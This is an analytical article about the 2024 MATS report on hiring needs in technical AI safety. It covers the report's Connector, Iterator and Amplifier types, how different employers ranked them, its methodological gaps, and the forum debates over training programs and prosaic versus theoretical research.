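# The MATS report "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" (2024)

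## How the report was made and the three types of worker it describes

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* is a report on hiring in technical AI safety, which covers research on making AI systems safe but not work on AI governance, policy or ethics. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 24 May 2024, originally titled *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. Yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people about the staff that safety teams wanted. They described three types of worker. Connectors link theory with experiments and create research agendas, Iterators make fast progress through experiments, and Amplifiers understand the research but contribute mostly by managing, communicating and organizing. They then ranked the types by how much different kinds of employer wanted them.

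### MATS in early 2024

MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes the program's fifth round, which ran while the interviews were getting under way. The program had 429 applicants and admitted 63 as scholars to work under about 20 mentors, who largely chose their own scholars. The core of the program was a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, from 8 January to 15 March. Scholars met their mentor at least weekly, wrote a research plan at the halfway point and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. Fifty of them applied to continue in an extension that lasted until July, and MATS accepted 36.

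According to yams and colleagues, developing the skills to contribute usually takes years, so the ten-week MATS program did better to pick applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from nothing. A program that works mainly by selection needs to choose applicants according to who will employ them afterwards. Mentors in the winter round thought that 23 of the 56 scholars they assessed could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year, and that nine could found a new safety research organization.

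The program was also large relative to its field. Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical safety researchers at about 500, so one round of MATS equaled about an eighth of the field. They worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research would unintentionally affect the makeup of the whole field. The worry had some basis, since 52% of the talks at the end of the winter round were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and MATS planned to reduce that share. Until then MATS had relied on a few people's intuition about what the field needed, and yams and colleagues thought the field had grown too big for that.

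### The research-leadership question

The study started from a narrower question about a common claim in AI safety, that the field was short, above all, of research leaders. One commenter in the forum thread *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones* called people who can identify research directions and then lead projects a key bottleneck, and wondered why career guides kept recommending software engineering when the world already has so many engineers. In his guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith wrote that most people agreed that anyone who can become a research lead with good, novel agendas should do so. MATS had a stake in the claim, since Rocket and colleagues describe research under an experienced mentor as crucial to developing research leads.

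yams and colleagues concluded that the claim was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It held mostly for mid-sized organizations whose existing leaders had run out of time, and even there soft skills often mattered more than strategic insight. Most smaller organizations had no such shortage, because they had formed around a founder's vision or had found senior advisors early, and so had plenty of ideas to work on. The authors give this answer in a footnote, as a finding from the preliminary stage of the work, and don't say how many interviewees it came from. It's best to read it as the hunch that shaped the rest of the study.

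### The interviews, and what a reader cannot check

The interviews took place in the winter and spring of 2024 and lasted 30 to 120 minutes each, for a total of between 15 and 62 hours. yams and Carson Jones did most of the work. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, scoped, managed and edited the project, and McKenna Fitzgerald advised. One of the lead authors later told a reader that four or five months of thinking had gone into the subject, and that much of the background had been cut from the published version for brevity.

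Every interviewee spoke on condition of anonymity. The authors attribute none of the overall views to any person or organization, and present them as "a collective, distilled consensus" that their team thought valuable and responsible to share. Anonymity probably made interviewees more candid, since a manager in a field of 500 people would be reluctant to say publicly which kinds of colleague are surplus. But it also means that readers have to take the synthesis on trust. The authors published no list of interviewees, no count of how many came from each type of organization, no interview questions, and no coding scheme (the rules for sorting what people said into categories).

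The report's most important omission is the number of interviews for each type of employer. It discusses five sources of demand: frontier AI companies (which it calls "scaling labs"), small organizations, growing organizations, academia, and the funders of independent researchers. MATS also interviewed people about governance. If the 31 interviews were spread evenly, each of these six groups would have about five. The real spread could easily have been lopsided, and the ranking for one type of employer might reflect ten interviews or two. MATS left governance organizations out of the analysis because it wasn't confident that it had enough data, so the rankings draw on fewer than 31 interviews, but the exact number is unknown.

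It's also hard to say who the 31 interviewees were. yams and colleagues list senior researchers, organization leaders, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. Some 18 months later, Kidd described them more narrowly to Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, as 31 "leaders or hiring managers" at all the major AI safety labs of the time. A hiring manager can report whom their team would hire now, whereas a strategist or social scientist is giving an opinion about what the field ought to have. The written description should carry more weight because it dates from the study itself and Kidd was speaking off the cuff. If it is right, an unknown part of the "demand" in the report is informed opinion from people who weren't hiring. A reader also can't tell whether any interviewees were MATS mentors or funders, though some overlap seems likely in a field this small.

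The report focuses on prosaic research because most of the jobs and money were there. This research assumes that advanced AI will be built with methods like today's. One of the report's authors told a reader that they had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organizations. The findings therefore describe what existing employers and funders wanted in early 2024.

### Connectors

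yams and colleagues describe Connectors as strong conceptual thinkers who connect current empirical work with theoretical understanding. They use original high-level ideas and theoretical models, rather than passing intuition or the prevailing opinion among colleagues, to decide which experiments to run and which research agendas to take seriously. Most can also design and run experiments themselves. They typically produce research agendas and threat models (accounts of how AI could come to do serious harm).

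The named examples are Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research; Evan Hubinger of Anthropic; and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. Kidd told Haimes that he once asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like him. Shlegeris suggested having them read game theory textbooks, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, where he finds his ideas.

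That answer partly explains why Connectors are slow to become useful. They first have to absorb many different conceptual models, and the report says that pure Connectors often take a long time to produce work that matters, though it doesn't estimate how long. For the same reason, it puts little emphasis on the difference between experienced and inexperienced Connectors.

### Iterators

An Iterator is mainly a good experimenter. yams and colleagues stress the "tight, efficient feedback loops" that Iterators set up for themselves and their teammates. In each loop, a researcher runs an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next experiment. Researchers who do this faster can answer more questions with the same time and computing power. The report's central example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, whom it credits with major contributions to a wide range of projects through good prioritization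 and the use of spare moments that others waste. It also names Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both known for interpretability, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

Iterators are the only type that "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" divides by experience, based on how they decide what to do next. An inexperienced Iterator may take up a problem simply because someone said it was useful, and will often start with the easy results. An experienced one relies on intuition and can act on a finding without first writing it up formally. They make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out, and know what to run as soon as a computer is free. Both kinds change their minds often. They differ in research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. According to the report, an Iterator can develop it through many rounds of experiments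 and by talking to the rest of the field.

"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" says that even inexperienced iterators can contribute a lot to a team with a big experimental workload, partly because nearly all of them have already proved themselves elsewhere, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. A recruit from outside AI safety may still need six months or more of extra training.

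The line between an Iterator and an engineer is less clear. One of the lead authors, answering a reader from Anthropic, described research engineer as a role that suits Iterators well. Kidd later insisted to Haimes that an Iterator is not an engineer who just executes a task. Kidd's example was a doctorate in quantum physics, spent forming new hypotheses and testing them in new ways while leaving the established theories in place. By that standard, a beginner who works on whatever others recommend would barely qualify, although the 2024 text plainly counts such people as Iterators. In the finding that employers wanted "Iterators", the word therefore covers everyone from a capable junior experimenter to someone like Olah.

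### Amplifiers

An Amplifier has enough context and technical ability to be useful as a researcher, but does best as a communicator, people manager or project manager. Amplifiers rarely generate research ideas. They either act as deputy to someone with stronger research taste, who picks the experiments, or work in field-building, which means enlarging and improving the field. yams and colleagues say that Amplifiers staff most field-building organizations, including MATS.

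"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" calls the impact of Amplifiers multiplicative, and one of its authors illustrated this with rough guesses in a reply to a reader. If a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output, that one hire is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The author said this holds only if the organization couldn't have taken on those Iterators without the manager and can find them after hiring the manager.

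Amplifiers can be useful soon after they arrive. Their skills come from ordinary work experience and carry over from other industries, and organizations often successfully hired Amplifiers who had little prior exposure to AI safety. "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" names four people for each of the other two types but none for Amplifiers. This makes the type the vaguest of the three, and Kidd later tried to clarify it by comparing Amplifiers to technical program managers at software companies.

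### How firm the types are

yams and colleagues don't claim much precision. They offer the types as "some handle on the complex network of skills" in safety research, and warn that abilities converge with experience, so that experienced researchers often can't be sorted neatly. Few people belong purely to one type, and the authors left out many influential researchers whose careers fitted none of them. Kidd's later remarks bear this out: Turner, a Connector in the 2024 text, reappears in the conversation with Haimes as someone who is great at both kinds of research.

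All eight of the named examples are prominent, established researchers, the group the report describes as hardest to classify. Leaving out the ambiguous cases makes the types look cleaner than they are. The scheme should work better on newcomers, who have more lopsided strengths and are the people MATS has to choose between. Nobody seems to have tested whether two mentors would classify the same applicant the same way. The report also discusses the three types "as though they were themselves professions", which is convenient but makes the warning easy to forget.

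### Earlier schemes

Before 2024, people usually divided the field by role. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, separated research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose. Rogers-Smith copied most of this into the 2022 guide but called helpers "contributors". In the guide, leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly, though each needs some of the other's skill. The guide also splits both roles into theoretical and empirical versions. In practice, the distinction between leads and contributors had a lot to do with credentials, since people with doctorates filled most of the lead roles.

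John Wentworth divided roles differently in *MATS Models*, his account of running a group in the summer 2022 round of MATS. He put participants in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a blend of distiller and facilitator. He reasoned that there are a huge number of possible theories and almost all of them are wrong or useless. Experiments help narrow them down, but unguided experiments would take far too many tries, so someone has to work out which questions would rule out the most theories at once. Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so he gave each job to a specialist. The distillitator draws out the theorist's half-formed intuitions by asking for examples and restating the argument, without steering, and then writes up the work for everyone else. Wentworth thought experimentalists were the easiest of the three to recruit and theory skills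 were the hardest to recognize.

yams and colleagues acknowledge both schemes, along with others by Vanessa Kosoy and Adam Shimi, and say that theirs differs in a way that matters for current jobs and funding. The overlap is considerable: a Connector looks a lot like a theorist who can also run experiments, and an Iterator like an experimentalist. But the new types don't line up with the old ranks. Rogers-Smith gives Christiano and Olah as his two examples of research leads who set novel agendas, and the MATS authors file the first under Connectors and the second under Iterators. So an Iterator can end up leading a field, and being one is no lower rung on a ladder.

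The larger addition is the Amplifier. Wentworth's distillitator comes closest, since they multiply other people's thinking and hold a team together, but they work on ideas within a group of three and do no hiring or line management. In the older lead and contributor scheme, whoever chooses the research also leads the project, so a shortage of managers looks the same as a shortage of ideas. The MATS report separates the two, which allowed it to call the research-leadership claim partly true because the mid-sized organizations were short of leadership, but much of what they lacked was management.

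## Which workers the report called scarce in May 2024

In spring 2024, most AI safety employers wanted Iterators most, but groups of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers more. Almost none were looking to hire another Connector. "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams", by yams and colleagues, presents these findings in four rankings.

| Where the work happens | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
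|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Organizations under 10 FTE | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organizations of 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators | A growing staff needs managers |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer existing agendas |

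Each ranking compares only two kinds of worker, and "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" doesn't estimate how wide the gap is. The ranking for small organizations is a bit odd, because machine learning engineers aren't one of the three types and the accompanying text never explains why Iterators rank above them. The report also warned that its priorities applied only at that time. Interviewees disagreed about future needs. MATS interviewed another 23 people in late 2025.

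### What each kind of employer wanted

Safety teams at frontier AI companies had more experiments in mind than they could run, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. yams and colleagues found that these teams most wanted experienced Iterators with strong machine learning backgrounds, who could plan and run a series of experiments without formally writing up each intermediate result.

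Nearly every job at these companies also required very good software skills. Almost everything the companies do involves their own code, and many developers would struggle in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Good code is also easier to build on, so a strong developer's work helps later projects. Even though the companies put iterators first, beginners were not guaranteed work, because someone fresh out of a ten-week program might well have lacked the experience these teams wanted.

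Organizations with fewer than 10 FTE were less demanding and wanted Iterators with some experience, though not necessarily a lot. Most existed because one Connector wanted a team to pursue an idea, so they had very little need for a second Connector. They rarely needed Amplifiers because they had little money and the founders usually had enough soft skills to run a small group.

That arrangement stopped working as staff numbers rose. At around 20 FTE, organizations began to strongly need people to manage staff, projects and research. The ranking covers organizations with 10 to 30 FTE, but it probably fits one with 25 better than one with 11.

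Several growing organizations would also have liked an Amplifier to have research vision and taste, but they told the interviewers that people with strong vision tended to be worse at things like compromise. The job strictly required working well with others, and the existing leaders could supply the vision, so these employers looked mainly for soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety. They were wary of candidates with strong opinions on strategy who might not cooperate with the current leadership. This is a sensible way to choose a manager, but it also screens out people who might challenge the organization's direction.

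The ranking for independent research required more inference. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but received too many speculative new agendas. They would have preferred more proposals on a few promising directions, such as those in requests for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy or the agendas of MATS mentors. yams and colleagues took this to mean that funders would want independent researchers to think like Iterators. That reading is reasonable, but it turns a preference about proposals into one about people.

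The table omits academics, though the report's interviews included them. They also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than frontier companies or small organizations did. Frontier companies and most small safety organizations mainly study the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Academics see it as one of several viable approaches. They value research that links transformers to older ideas about artificial intelligence more than solving problems specific to transformers for their own sake. This fits their greater interest in Connectors, since connecting one body of ideas to another is close to what the report means by the term.

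### Where new workers could come from

Employers may badly want a type of worker that is still easy to find. To compare supply, yams and colleagues asked how much the general job market values each type, how easily such workers can be trained outside the field, and how much of what AI safety needs that training leaves out. They then asked similar questions about training within the field.

"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" describes Connectors as the hardest to find. According to the report, hiring them ready-made from outside is nearly impossible, because by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it, ideally in conversation with a range of experts. These experts are mostly short of time and often work in offices or groups that newcomers can't freely enter. A program training many Connectors would have to fund years of this with little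 finished work along the way.

Iterators are easier to train. Universities, companies and coding bootcamps turn out plenty of people with the right general profile, though not always with the mix of research judgment and coding speed that the top jobs require. According to the report, someone with proven technical ability and an interest in AI safety can become "an arguably useful researcher relatively quickly" when given a problem and a supportive community. Employers were still short of Iterators, and the report describes this as a sign that the field was paying too little attention to training them.

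Amplifiers mostly learn their skills in ordinary jobs, and business training already concentrates on communication and management. A recruit would mainly need time to learn the background of AI safety and get used to its culture. The report even suggested that the field might not need to train Amplifiers at all.

### Why so few Amplifiers arrived

This is hard to reconcile with another of the report's findings. If managers are plentiful and can move between industries, growing organizations should have been able to hire them. But yams and colleagues saw too few Amplifiers entering from other fields, and too few technical staff moving into management, to meet demand. They proposed either recruiting harder among outside professionals or teaching soft skills to people already interested in AI safety. The second proposal conflicts somewhat with their suggestion that such training might be unnecessary.

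Most of the tension comes from equating Amplifiers with people who have soft skills. Soft skills are common, but by the report's definition an Amplifier could also be useful as a researcher, and far fewer people have both soft skills and research ability. In January 2026, Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that hiring great managers with research experience means "trying to hit two bullseyes".

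Kidd told Haimes that people can pick up operations skills by joining a well-run organization, whereas technical skills are harder to learn on the job. He thought this was why most people in Amplifier roles, himself included, were former researchers who had burned out on research. If so, Amplifiers come mostly from researchers willing to stop doing research, a much smaller group than managers in general.

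Low status may put some of them off. Haimes and Kidd both described people's faces falling when someone at an AI safety event or office said they worked in operations. But MATS had recently hired only 2 to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, so there was no obvious lack of applicants. Kidd answered that Amplifier roles require more technical experience than operations roles. The field could easily have had plenty of applicants for operations jobs while still having too few research managers.

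There was also no clear way to become an Amplifier. Relatively few MATS alumni had taken such roles, according to Kidd, and by early 2026 the field had more programs for startup founders than for Amplifiers. Kidd has been campaigning for more attention to Amplifiers, so he isn't neutral. Still, his account explains the shortage better than the 2024 text does, and it suggests recruiting harder among general managers would have helped less than the authors hoped.

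### The claimed surplus of Connectors

yams and colleagues also observed that few organizations wanted to hire Connectors, while large numbers of aspiring Connectors were apparently applying to MATS and similar programs. They concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors who weren't equipped to refine their ideas or take on leadership positions in the job and funding market of the time.

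The complaint was mostly about the quality of people's ideas. Asked whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good", because many people offering ideas didn't have good ones. Most organizations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. But even a famous Connector could be a poor fit if an organization's leaders didn't believe in that person's ideas.

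So there could be too many beginners and too few proven Connectors at the same time. One possible reason, based on the supply-side comparison, is that people can start theorizing about AI safety on their own but need regular argument with busy experts to get good at it, so many would get stuck partway.

The evidence for the surplus is thin. The report doesn't state how many applicants looked like aspiring Connectors or who made that judgment, and it qualifies the claim with "potentially." The claim rests on a mismatch between applicants and vacancies, and whether vacancies are the right measure of what the field needs is a separate dispute.

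### The objection from Anthropic's interpretability team

MATS also posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for frontier companies. They said their team saw managers as the most important role it was hiring for, and cited the hiring plans in Anthropic's April bulletin, *Circuits Updates* (2024). The team expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. It was struggling to fill the role because it wanted one person who had research or engineering experience, was good at managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda.

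The commenter also thought the report undervalued research engineers. Their example was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a then-recent paper on extracting interpretable features from one of Anthropic's Claude models. They said the work would have been completely impossible without engineers solving very hard problems.

One of the report's authors agreed with the comment and said it didn't conflict with the findings, since the report described a whole category of employer and the commenter described a single team. The disagreement about research engineers was mostly about labels, because the author counted them as a kind of Iterator with somewhat different technical requirements. The author suggested that a software developer could prepare well for the job by running experiments that required building many of their own tools. But if research engineers are Iterators, it is even less clear how to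 interpret the ranking for small organizations, which puts machine learning engineers below Iterators.

On managers, the reply is only partly convincing. Its main point was that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, so the two types don't count equally when someone decides how many of each to train. This would reconcile the two views if the rankings showed how many people of each type an employer wants. The ranking for organizations of 10 to 30 FTE can't mean that, because no group of 20 wants more managers than researchers. A higher rank there must mean that the next hire of that type matters more. On that reading, Anthropic's interpretability team was a real exception to the ranking for frontier companies.

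Team size may explain the exception. Anthropic said its interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, close to the size at which the report found that independent organizations start to need managers. The team was part of a much larger company, but it seems to have had the needs of a growing organization. If so, team size predicts the need for managers better than the type of employer does, but the table doesn't show this because it gives frontier companies a single ranking regardless of team size.

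The author also predicted that if management held Anthropic back badly enough, the company would make the job less demanding. Google DeepMind had already done so by separating people managers from research leads. An undated Anthropic advertisement, which lists *Scaling Monosemanticity* among the interpretability team's publications, describes a similar split. Anthropic thought leading a larger team involved four disciplines, too many for one person to sustain, so it paired technical leads with team managers who handled people and projects. This fits the prediction, though Anthropic may already have split the role when the author made it. According to another undated listing, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the team had no open manager positions and was hiring engineers and scientists instead.

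### The most numerous need and the most limiting one

An employer can want far more Iterators than managers and still be held back mainly by a lack of managers. The interpretability team, for example, hired 10 people in 2023. If it wanted another 10 researchers, it would need only one or two new managers, based on the author's figure of 5 to 10 Iterators per manager, but the researchers couldn't join until someone was there to manage them.

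The author gave a larger example in a reply to another reader, saying that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. About four in five of those hires are Iterators. If an employer had no spare management capacity and found only four Amplifiers, each able to manage five people, it could take on only 20 Iterators. The other 30 places would stay empty however many good candidates applied, and a fifth Amplifier would let the employer fill five of them.

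If the employer instead finds all 10 Amplifiers but only 20 Iterators, Iterators are the limit, because another manager would have nobody to manage. Which type is scarcer therefore depends on how many good Iterators are available for each good manager, and yams and colleagues give no figures for that. The author pointed out that many organizations promote managers from staff who have been there for more than a year, which reduces the number of Amplifiers they need from outside. But each promotion also takes someone away from experiments.

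The author's estimate that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees understates what the employer loses when the post stays empty. If the employer couldn't have hired the team without a manager, it loses the work of all 5 to 10 people. Halving that figure only divides up the credit for their work.

Actual team sizes also vary a lot. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others, and that he believed one person on an Anthropic safety team managed 18. At 18 per manager, three Amplifiers would be enough for 50 Iterators. But Kidd presented such teams as a reason employers needed recruits who could soon become managers, not as a model of efficiency. Candidates with only technical skills often fell short.

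The request for 50 Iterators is best treated as a wish, and the proportions of each type of worker requested are more informative than the totals. Ten such requests would have doubled a field of about 500 people. "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" also names funding as a constraint, though a lesser one than management, and a grant-funded group of eight people was surely not about to hire 60 more.

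### Diminishing returns

The reader who prompted that example had questioned whether demand for workers is a good guide to their impact. If 100 people already work on interpretability, the reader wrote, they are probably getting most of the easy results, and further Iterators will add less and less. The reader allowed that hiring more might still be worthwhile if powerful AI was close and the field needed usable research quickly.

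The author agreed that adding more of one kind of worker brings diminishing returns, but thought the field was nowhere near that point. Interviewees were pursuing many different agendas, and each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators with enough managers and money. The author would have raised the reader's figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude, which implies at least 10,000 people on one line of research. That's hard to take literally, since it is about 20 times the size of the whole field.

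Staffing numbers support a more modest version of the reply. Anthropic estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how models compute their answers. The reader's figure of 100 was twice that. These numbers can't show when returns begin to fall, but the field was not crowded.

The author then conceded that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together on mechanistic interpretability would achieve more than 30 Iterators. If that's even roughly true, adding Iterators brings quickly diminishing returns unless Amplifiers and Connectors are added too. The author therefore wanted the field to favor Iterators and Amplifiers "for at least a few months", without ruling out a later need for more Connectors.

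### Asking a company how many CEOs it wants

The mixed team of seven has one Connector, or about 14%, while Connectors make up only 2 or 3% of the request for 50 Iterators. The gap makes sense if a research agenda needs one or two Connectors however many people work on it. An established organization already has its Connector and mostly wants people to carry out the work, whereas a new one needs a Connector to start.

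A commenter whom the author addressed as Jamie objected to this method, writing that asking current organizations how many Connectors they need "feels a bit like asking a company how many ...". A company will answer that it already has one, but that doesn't mean the economy has enough people who can start and run companies.

The author didn't dispute the analogy, and explained that yams and colleagues had mostly left founders aside because the answer depended on broader questions of AI safety strategy. Most small organizations form around a Connector, so much of the demand for Connectors would come from organizations that don't exist yet, which a survey of existing employers can't count. Kidd later gave The Cognitive Revolution a similar explanation for the lack of vacancies, saying that people who are good at this work are already well known and often lead their own organizations.

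The objection is weaker against the evidence from funders. A funder of independent research has no position as founder to protect and could back as many new agendas as it liked, yet the funders in the study also wanted more work on existing ones. Jamie found this slightly surprising, and said the report had convinced them to give more weight to finding and supporting Iterators.

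## Advice to training programs and the dispute over conceptual researchers, 2024 to 2025

A training program that accepts the rankings still has to select the right people from several hundred applicants and give them useful training in ten weeks. Both tasks are much harder for some of the three types than for others.

### Recognizing and developing each type

Iterators are the easiest to spot from an application, and yams and colleagues gave two rules of thumb for doing so. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality is the better Iterator. If two applicants get the same score on CodeSignal, an automated programming test, the faster one is stronger. In training, some Iterators improve quickly, others slowly, and some never lead a team, but they can contribute along the way.

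Connectors are extremely hard to recognize in advance. Often nobody notices their potential until they are contributing to the field or talking regularly with people in it. A few interviewees thought that a measure of general intelligence, or even a CodeSignal score, would identify them. Most favored extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One suggested that a program seeking Connectors should interview every applicant who passes a first screen, because this would be cheaper and more accurate than tests and written questions. Some MATS mentors already interviewed more than a tenth of their applicants and relied mainly on those interviews.

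Connectors need to argue regularly with experts, partly because they are more likely than Iterators to get stuck on their first idea. yams and colleagues describe a common failure in which someone builds a complete theory of how advanced AI will go wrong. The theory earns respect, but no current experiment can correct it, and its author doesn't explain it well enough for others to use. The field then rejects the theory, and its author stops developing as a researcher.

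Amplifiers' backgrounds vary too much for a standard profile, but management experience is the best sign of a good candidate. For training, yams and colleagues suggest management coaching and an introductory course such as AI Safety Fundamentals.

Little of this fits into ten weeks, so MATS relied on finding people who were nearly ready. Kidd later told Haimes that, more generally, he thinks choosing researchers matters more than training them, because a small number of people produce most of the impact. MATS therefore looks for people it can move fastest into leading research or building the field, rather than those who would gain most from the program. This policy is defensible, but it makes the program's contribution hard to measure, since someone who arrives 90% ready might have got the same job anyway. Kidd also believes that MATS rarely turns away really good people. Checking this would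 require following the careers of rejected applicants, and he cited no such data.

### Three conclusions for MATS

yams and colleagues drew three conclusions for their own program. MATS should weight its intake toward Iterators, who are comparatively easy to identify, train and place, and who often do well in Connector-like roles once they have enough experience. It should avoid choices that select strongly against Amplifiers, because existing efforts to recruit or train them weren't meeting demand. And it should give Connectors regular contact with good researchers and let them direct their own development. For them, MATS should be "less as a bootcamp and more as a residency program", and judging them by what they produce in the short term would do them a disservice.

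The advice on Amplifiers is surprisingly modest, given that growing organizations wanted them most. The report advises MATS not to screen them out but proposes no way to bring them in. The advice on Connectors is more generous but harder to follow, because a residency suits someone who needs years of conversation, and MATS could offer only ten weeks and, for some, a few months' extension.

One of the lead authors told a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum that the list was only partly a ranking, and that they personally would not trade any of the three off against the others. The same author's estimate of whom to train for a new safety team at an existing organization was five to ten Iterators and one or two Amplifiers. It included no Connectors, so a program that followed it would need another reason to admit them.

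### Compulsory and optional seminars

MATS made seminars compulsory in its 3.0 round and optional in 4.0 and 5.0, the last of which ran in winter 2023-24. yams and colleagues found that scholars valued the seminars less on average when they had to attend. Scholars also valued the AI Safety Fundamentals readings and discussion groups less when these were compulsory than when MATS offered a similar list as an option. The authors concluded that compulsory sessions take time away from research and that scholars know what is best for them.

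They published no ratings, so a reader can't tell how big the difference was. The comparison would also favor optional seminars even if requiring attendance did no harm. Suppose 30 scholars would rate a seminar 8 out of 10 and another 30 would rate it 4. If all 60 have to attend, the average is 6, but if only the first 30 attend, the same seminar averages 8. The authors partly recognize this, since they say people choose to attend because they already consider the session valuable. The scholars also changed from round to round, and the ratings measure how much people liked a seminar rather than whether they learned anything from it.

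A second comparison has a similar problem. MATS 4.0 offered far more seminars than 5.0, with lower average ratings and attendance. yams and colleagues took this as a sign that optional events lose value as they multiply, but they also say that MATS prioritized its best speakers in 5.0, so either change could explain the better ratings. Attendance also fell over the course of a program as scholars put research first and made friends. MATS decided to run fewer optional events and build a collection of resources for particular situations. That may well have been right, but these comparisons do little to support it and can't show whether scholars missed something they would have needed later.

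### Paper counts and fast coding

A reader on LessWrong thought the two rules for spotting Iterators were too strong. The reader argued that two good papers can differ tenfold in the work behind them, that some worthwhile projects never lead to a paper, and that managers often decide which projects continue. Some researchers have also made a career of getting their names on as many papers as possible. The reader wrote that a fast CodeSignal time mostly shows familiarity with a small set of patterns, and that candidates can game the test. Senior engineers need to write code that others can read and maintain, which often takes longer. The reader would have accepted the weaker claim that these measures are somewhat informative when there are too many applicants to assess properly.

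Kidd largely agreed, and said MATS didn't want to rely too heavily on test scores or publication counts. The original rule for papers applied only when quality was equal, but judging quality is the hard part. The objection also affects the first of the three conclusions. MATS favored Iterators partly because they are easy to identify, but they seem less so if the measures are this rough.

### What employers pay for and what alignment requires

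The main dispute in the LessWrong comments was about whether employers' wishes were the right thing to study. It began with a footnote that originally defined technical AI safety as research that mainly studies the current technological paradigm, with a preference for theory grounded in experiment. Tsvi, a commenter who favors theoretical work, objected that pure mathematics is technical too, and that the right word for the research described was "prosaic". He wanted newcomers to be told that prosaic work, although easier to make progress on and better funded, is "inevitably streetlighting". The term comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

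Kidd answered that the interviews hadn't excluded theorists and that MATS had supported several theoretical agendas, including Kosoy's and Wentworth's. He changed the footnote to cover "current and future technological paradigms" and added a sentence saying the authors saw few opportunities for people doing non-prosaic, theoretical research.

Tsvi thought this improved the footnote, but that it still conflicted with the title, which was then *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. In his view, the report treated what people in the field say they could use help with as what the world needs to solve alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend. He expected the reply that experts' combined guesses are the best available, and argued that this depends on how well the experts know how to turn effort into progress. He had the impression that, at least a couple of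 years earlier, nearly all of them would have admitted that their plans wouldn't work. If so, the field needs newcomers to try something else more than it needs them to help the experts.

Kidd replied that "talent needs" meant jobs and grants that could use talented people, and that the claim was generally descriptive. The report did not cover which jobs ought to exist. Tsvi accepted that he had misread the phrase. Another reader still found the title misleading, and yams and colleagues changed it to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

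The disagreement continued after the new title settled the wording. Tsvi believed that the most direct help would come from novel ideas outside the current paradigm, and that the field should strongly encourage able newcomers to look for them. Kidd pointed out that these newcomers would find few mentors, jobs or grants while they developed. Tsvi saw that scarcity as part of the problem. He assumed that funders get their sense of what matters from thousands of small conversations, almost all about prosaic work. In his view, they therefore see little importance in supporting a bright young person without a plan for three years. Few people ask for such support, which makes it seem unneeded.

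Another commenter made the point with an extreme case, a field with 10,000 people working on mechanistic interpretability and ten on agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them). Almost all the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and most researchers would call it the most promising direction. A training program that followed a survey of employers would produce more interpretability researchers, whether or not the field was on the right track.

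Kidd's defense supports the report's rankings better than its advice. The report recommends that MATS favor Iterators, and yams and colleagues wrote that they aimed to influence the paths of new researchers. Basing that advice on what employers want assumes that employers are broadly right about the research. They may be, but 31 interviews about hiring can't establish that.

The alternative also had practical problems. Kidd suggested exploratory PhDs and offered to consider funding them. Tsvi looked at a list of sympathetic academics and guessed that perhaps one or two of the dozen or so he knew something about would really give a student the freedom to explore. Kidd also offered to consider funding a revival of Refine, a short-lived program for developing new alignment agendas, but Tsvi thought a new version would have to run about ten times as long. Kidd doubted that, even with much more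 money to give away, no-strings stipends would work without mentors and a way for recipients to tell whether they were making progress.

The last difficulty is the most serious. When asked how a theorist would check ideas against reality, Tsvi answered that they should study minds, and that introspection gives the best access to a mind. The questioner thought introspection was highly unreliable and expected the most useful research to come from simple experiments with surprising results. A funder who took Tsvi's advice would have trouble telling whether the research was failing or succeeding slowly.

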